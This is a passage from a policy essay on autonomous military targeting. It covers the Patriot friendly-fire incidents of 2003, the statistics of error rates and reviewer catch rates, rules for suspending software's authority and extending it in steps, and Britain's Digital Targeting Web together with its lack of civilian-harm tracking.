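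The British military inquiry, published in 2004, found that the classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only the threat from Iraq. The crew saw a missile symbol apparently coming towards them on their screen. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

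According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, while ARI gives ten seconds or less for the engagement. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had displayed its target as a ballistic missile.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently with success, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so few real missiles, even a tiny error rate matters. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would make about four such mistakes while engaging the nine real missiles. To support a claim that the error rate is below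 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials with friendly aircraft and no mistakes.

Peacetime tests probably could not have reproduced that much air traffic over so many batteries, let alone a battery without its radios and an aircraft whose identification had failed. But more testing would not have helped with the poor performance of the identification system, which was already known. The board said it had appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

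The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and a better shared picture of the airspace. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot, with changes to the software, displays and training to support this. Patriot's designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, but the army used it where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

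### Monitoring and suspension

Hepworth and colleagues divide mission command into setting intent, assigning roles, imposing constraints, and then monitoring progress. Testing and operating limits help with the work before launch, and monitoring has to detect problems that they did not reveal or prevent.

The commander can spot some signs of trouble without knowing whether the software was right. On the commander's road, it should flag about 68 of every 1,000 vehicles, though the count will usually vary between 52 and 84 by chance. If it flags 110, something has changed. There may be more launchers, or the software may have started flagging a new model of lorry. A sudden rise in images unlike the training data, or in disagreements between two sensors, is a similar warning.

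These checks miss a fault that leaves the totals unchanged. If the software starts missing ten launchers and wrongly flags ten more buses, it still flags 68 vehicles. To catch that, people have to examine a random sample of the vehicles it assessed, including some it did not flag, and establish what each one was.

The force should decide beforehand which conditions end the permission. If the flag rate leaves its normal range, navigation becomes unreliable, or someone installs new software, the system could return automatically to human approval for each attack. Without a radio link, nobody can approve an attack, so the system has to hold fire by default. Returning to human approval also requires enough reviewers, and a headquarters that cut its targeting staff because the software was working well cannot take back a thousand decisions a day.

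It makes sense to let many people suspend a permission but only a few restore it. An operator who sees a drone turn towards a bus shouldn't need a general's consent to stop the drone. Restoring the permission should require an explanation of what went wrong, accepted by someone who isn't judged by the number of strikes. Because units running the same software version share its faults, a suspension should normally cover all of them.

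The rule needs an exception for defences against incoming missiles, because switching off automatic fire may mean losing the ship. A suspension might instead limit automatic fire to very low, very fast objects and leave the crew to decide about the rest. Partial suspensions can also fail, as the Patriot standby order did on 2 April.

### Extending authority in steps

A force could start by requiring human approval for every attack and relax the requirement as the system proves reliable, instead of granting full authority after a test. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, sets out such a scheme for office teams that use AI. The software moves up or down between tiers of autonomy according to measurable criteria. Bara demonstrates the scheme with an invented scenario and leaves field trials to later work.

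Real use can supply trials that no test range could, but a trial counts only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the software's errors and have approved 300 attacks without finding one. The upper limit on the error rate, at about 95% confidence, is then 3/(300 × 0.2), or 5%. It would be 1% if they caught every error. At a 20% catch rate, they would need 1,500 approvals without finding an error to lower the limit to 1%.

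The share of errors that staff catch may also fall over time. Bara warns that experienced staff detect AI errors well at first, but that their detection rate "declines silently" as they get less practice at the work. If it drops from 20% to 10%, the number of recorded errors halves even though the software is no better. A force that gives software more authority when recorded errors fall would then do so because the checking had got worse. Planted test cases would reveal the decline.

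Testing until the software does well can also produce a misleading record. Software that fails once in 100 trials will eventually go 300 trials without a failure, after about 1,900 trials on average. A force that waits for such a run and then gives the software more authority has learned almost nothing from it. The force has to fix the starting point and the number of trials beforehand, and count earlier failures.

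The next tier may also contain different situations. Two thousand approved attacks on open roads are weak evidence about how the software would perform in a town. They are also weak evidence about how it would perform without review, if the reviewer was rejecting its worst proposals. One remedy is to have the software record what it would have done by itself while a person still decides, and then compare its choices and the person's with the facts. Without steps like this, a force mainly gets used to the machine and gains little evidence about how it would perform alone.

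### Britain's targeting plans and uncounted errors

Britain is about to extend the role of software in targeting without a reliable count of past mistakes. In May 2025 the defence ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, the people or systems that decide, and weapons across all the armed forces. The government pledged more than a billion pounds and promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. It wants forces to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes the foundations as strong but recommends that the ministry test the connections in exercises at realistic scale and balance assurance against the pace of software delivery.

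British ministers promise human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, described this involvement as "context-appropriate", according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the Ministry of Defence's claims on AI weapons are "vague to the point of meaninglessness". War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and for openness about how the forces use these systems.

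Testing before use would not show what happens afterwards. An independent study for the UK Ministry of Defence, completed in November 2025, found that British defence has no central register of civilian harm, no formal system for tracking it and no formal procedure for investigating it. Systems from the Iraq and Afghanistan campaigns had fallen out of use. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026) reports these findings from a summary that the ministry released in April 2026. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, says the ministry will not publish the full study.

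The Ministry of Defence (2026) draws the more favourable conclusion in the same summary that British practice matches emerging international standards and in several areas exceeds them, especially in preventing harm before an attack. When an MP asked in December 2025 whether the ministry would start tracking civilian harm from explosive weapons, the minister Al Carns answered that British forces carry out "rigorous assessments before and after striking" (Parallel Parliament, *Military Operations*, 2025). In another parliamentary answer, the ministry said that it investigates any credible report of harm.

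Both accounts can be accurate, because a force may take great care before each strike and still not know how often it was wrong. In ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian. A tribunal ruled in January 2026 that the defence ministry could withhold its documents on that case, but the judges criticised the lack of any published procedure for dealing with civilian harm, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*.

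The meaning of a count of one depends on what share of wrongful deaths the ministry would have discovered. Suppose a force made 3,000 strikes and recorded a single wrongful one. If it would have noticed every wrongful strike, the record supports a rate below about 0.16%. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the record supports only a rate below about 1.6%. Aircraft cameras rarely show who was inside a building, so a force that relies on its own video and outside reports may notice few of its wrongful strikes.

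*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, links Britain's plans for autonomous targeting to this failure to record harm. Other countries have the same weakness. Airwars finds that American reporting, tracking and investigation of civilian harm have all worsened.

The study recommends that Britain set up a tracking system, formalise investigations and make more use of open sources after strikes. To help judge software, each entry would also need to record the version in use, the confidence it gave, the operating limits in force and what a later investigation found. If the ministry starts counting mistakes only after the software is in service, it will have no record of how often people made the same mistakes without it.
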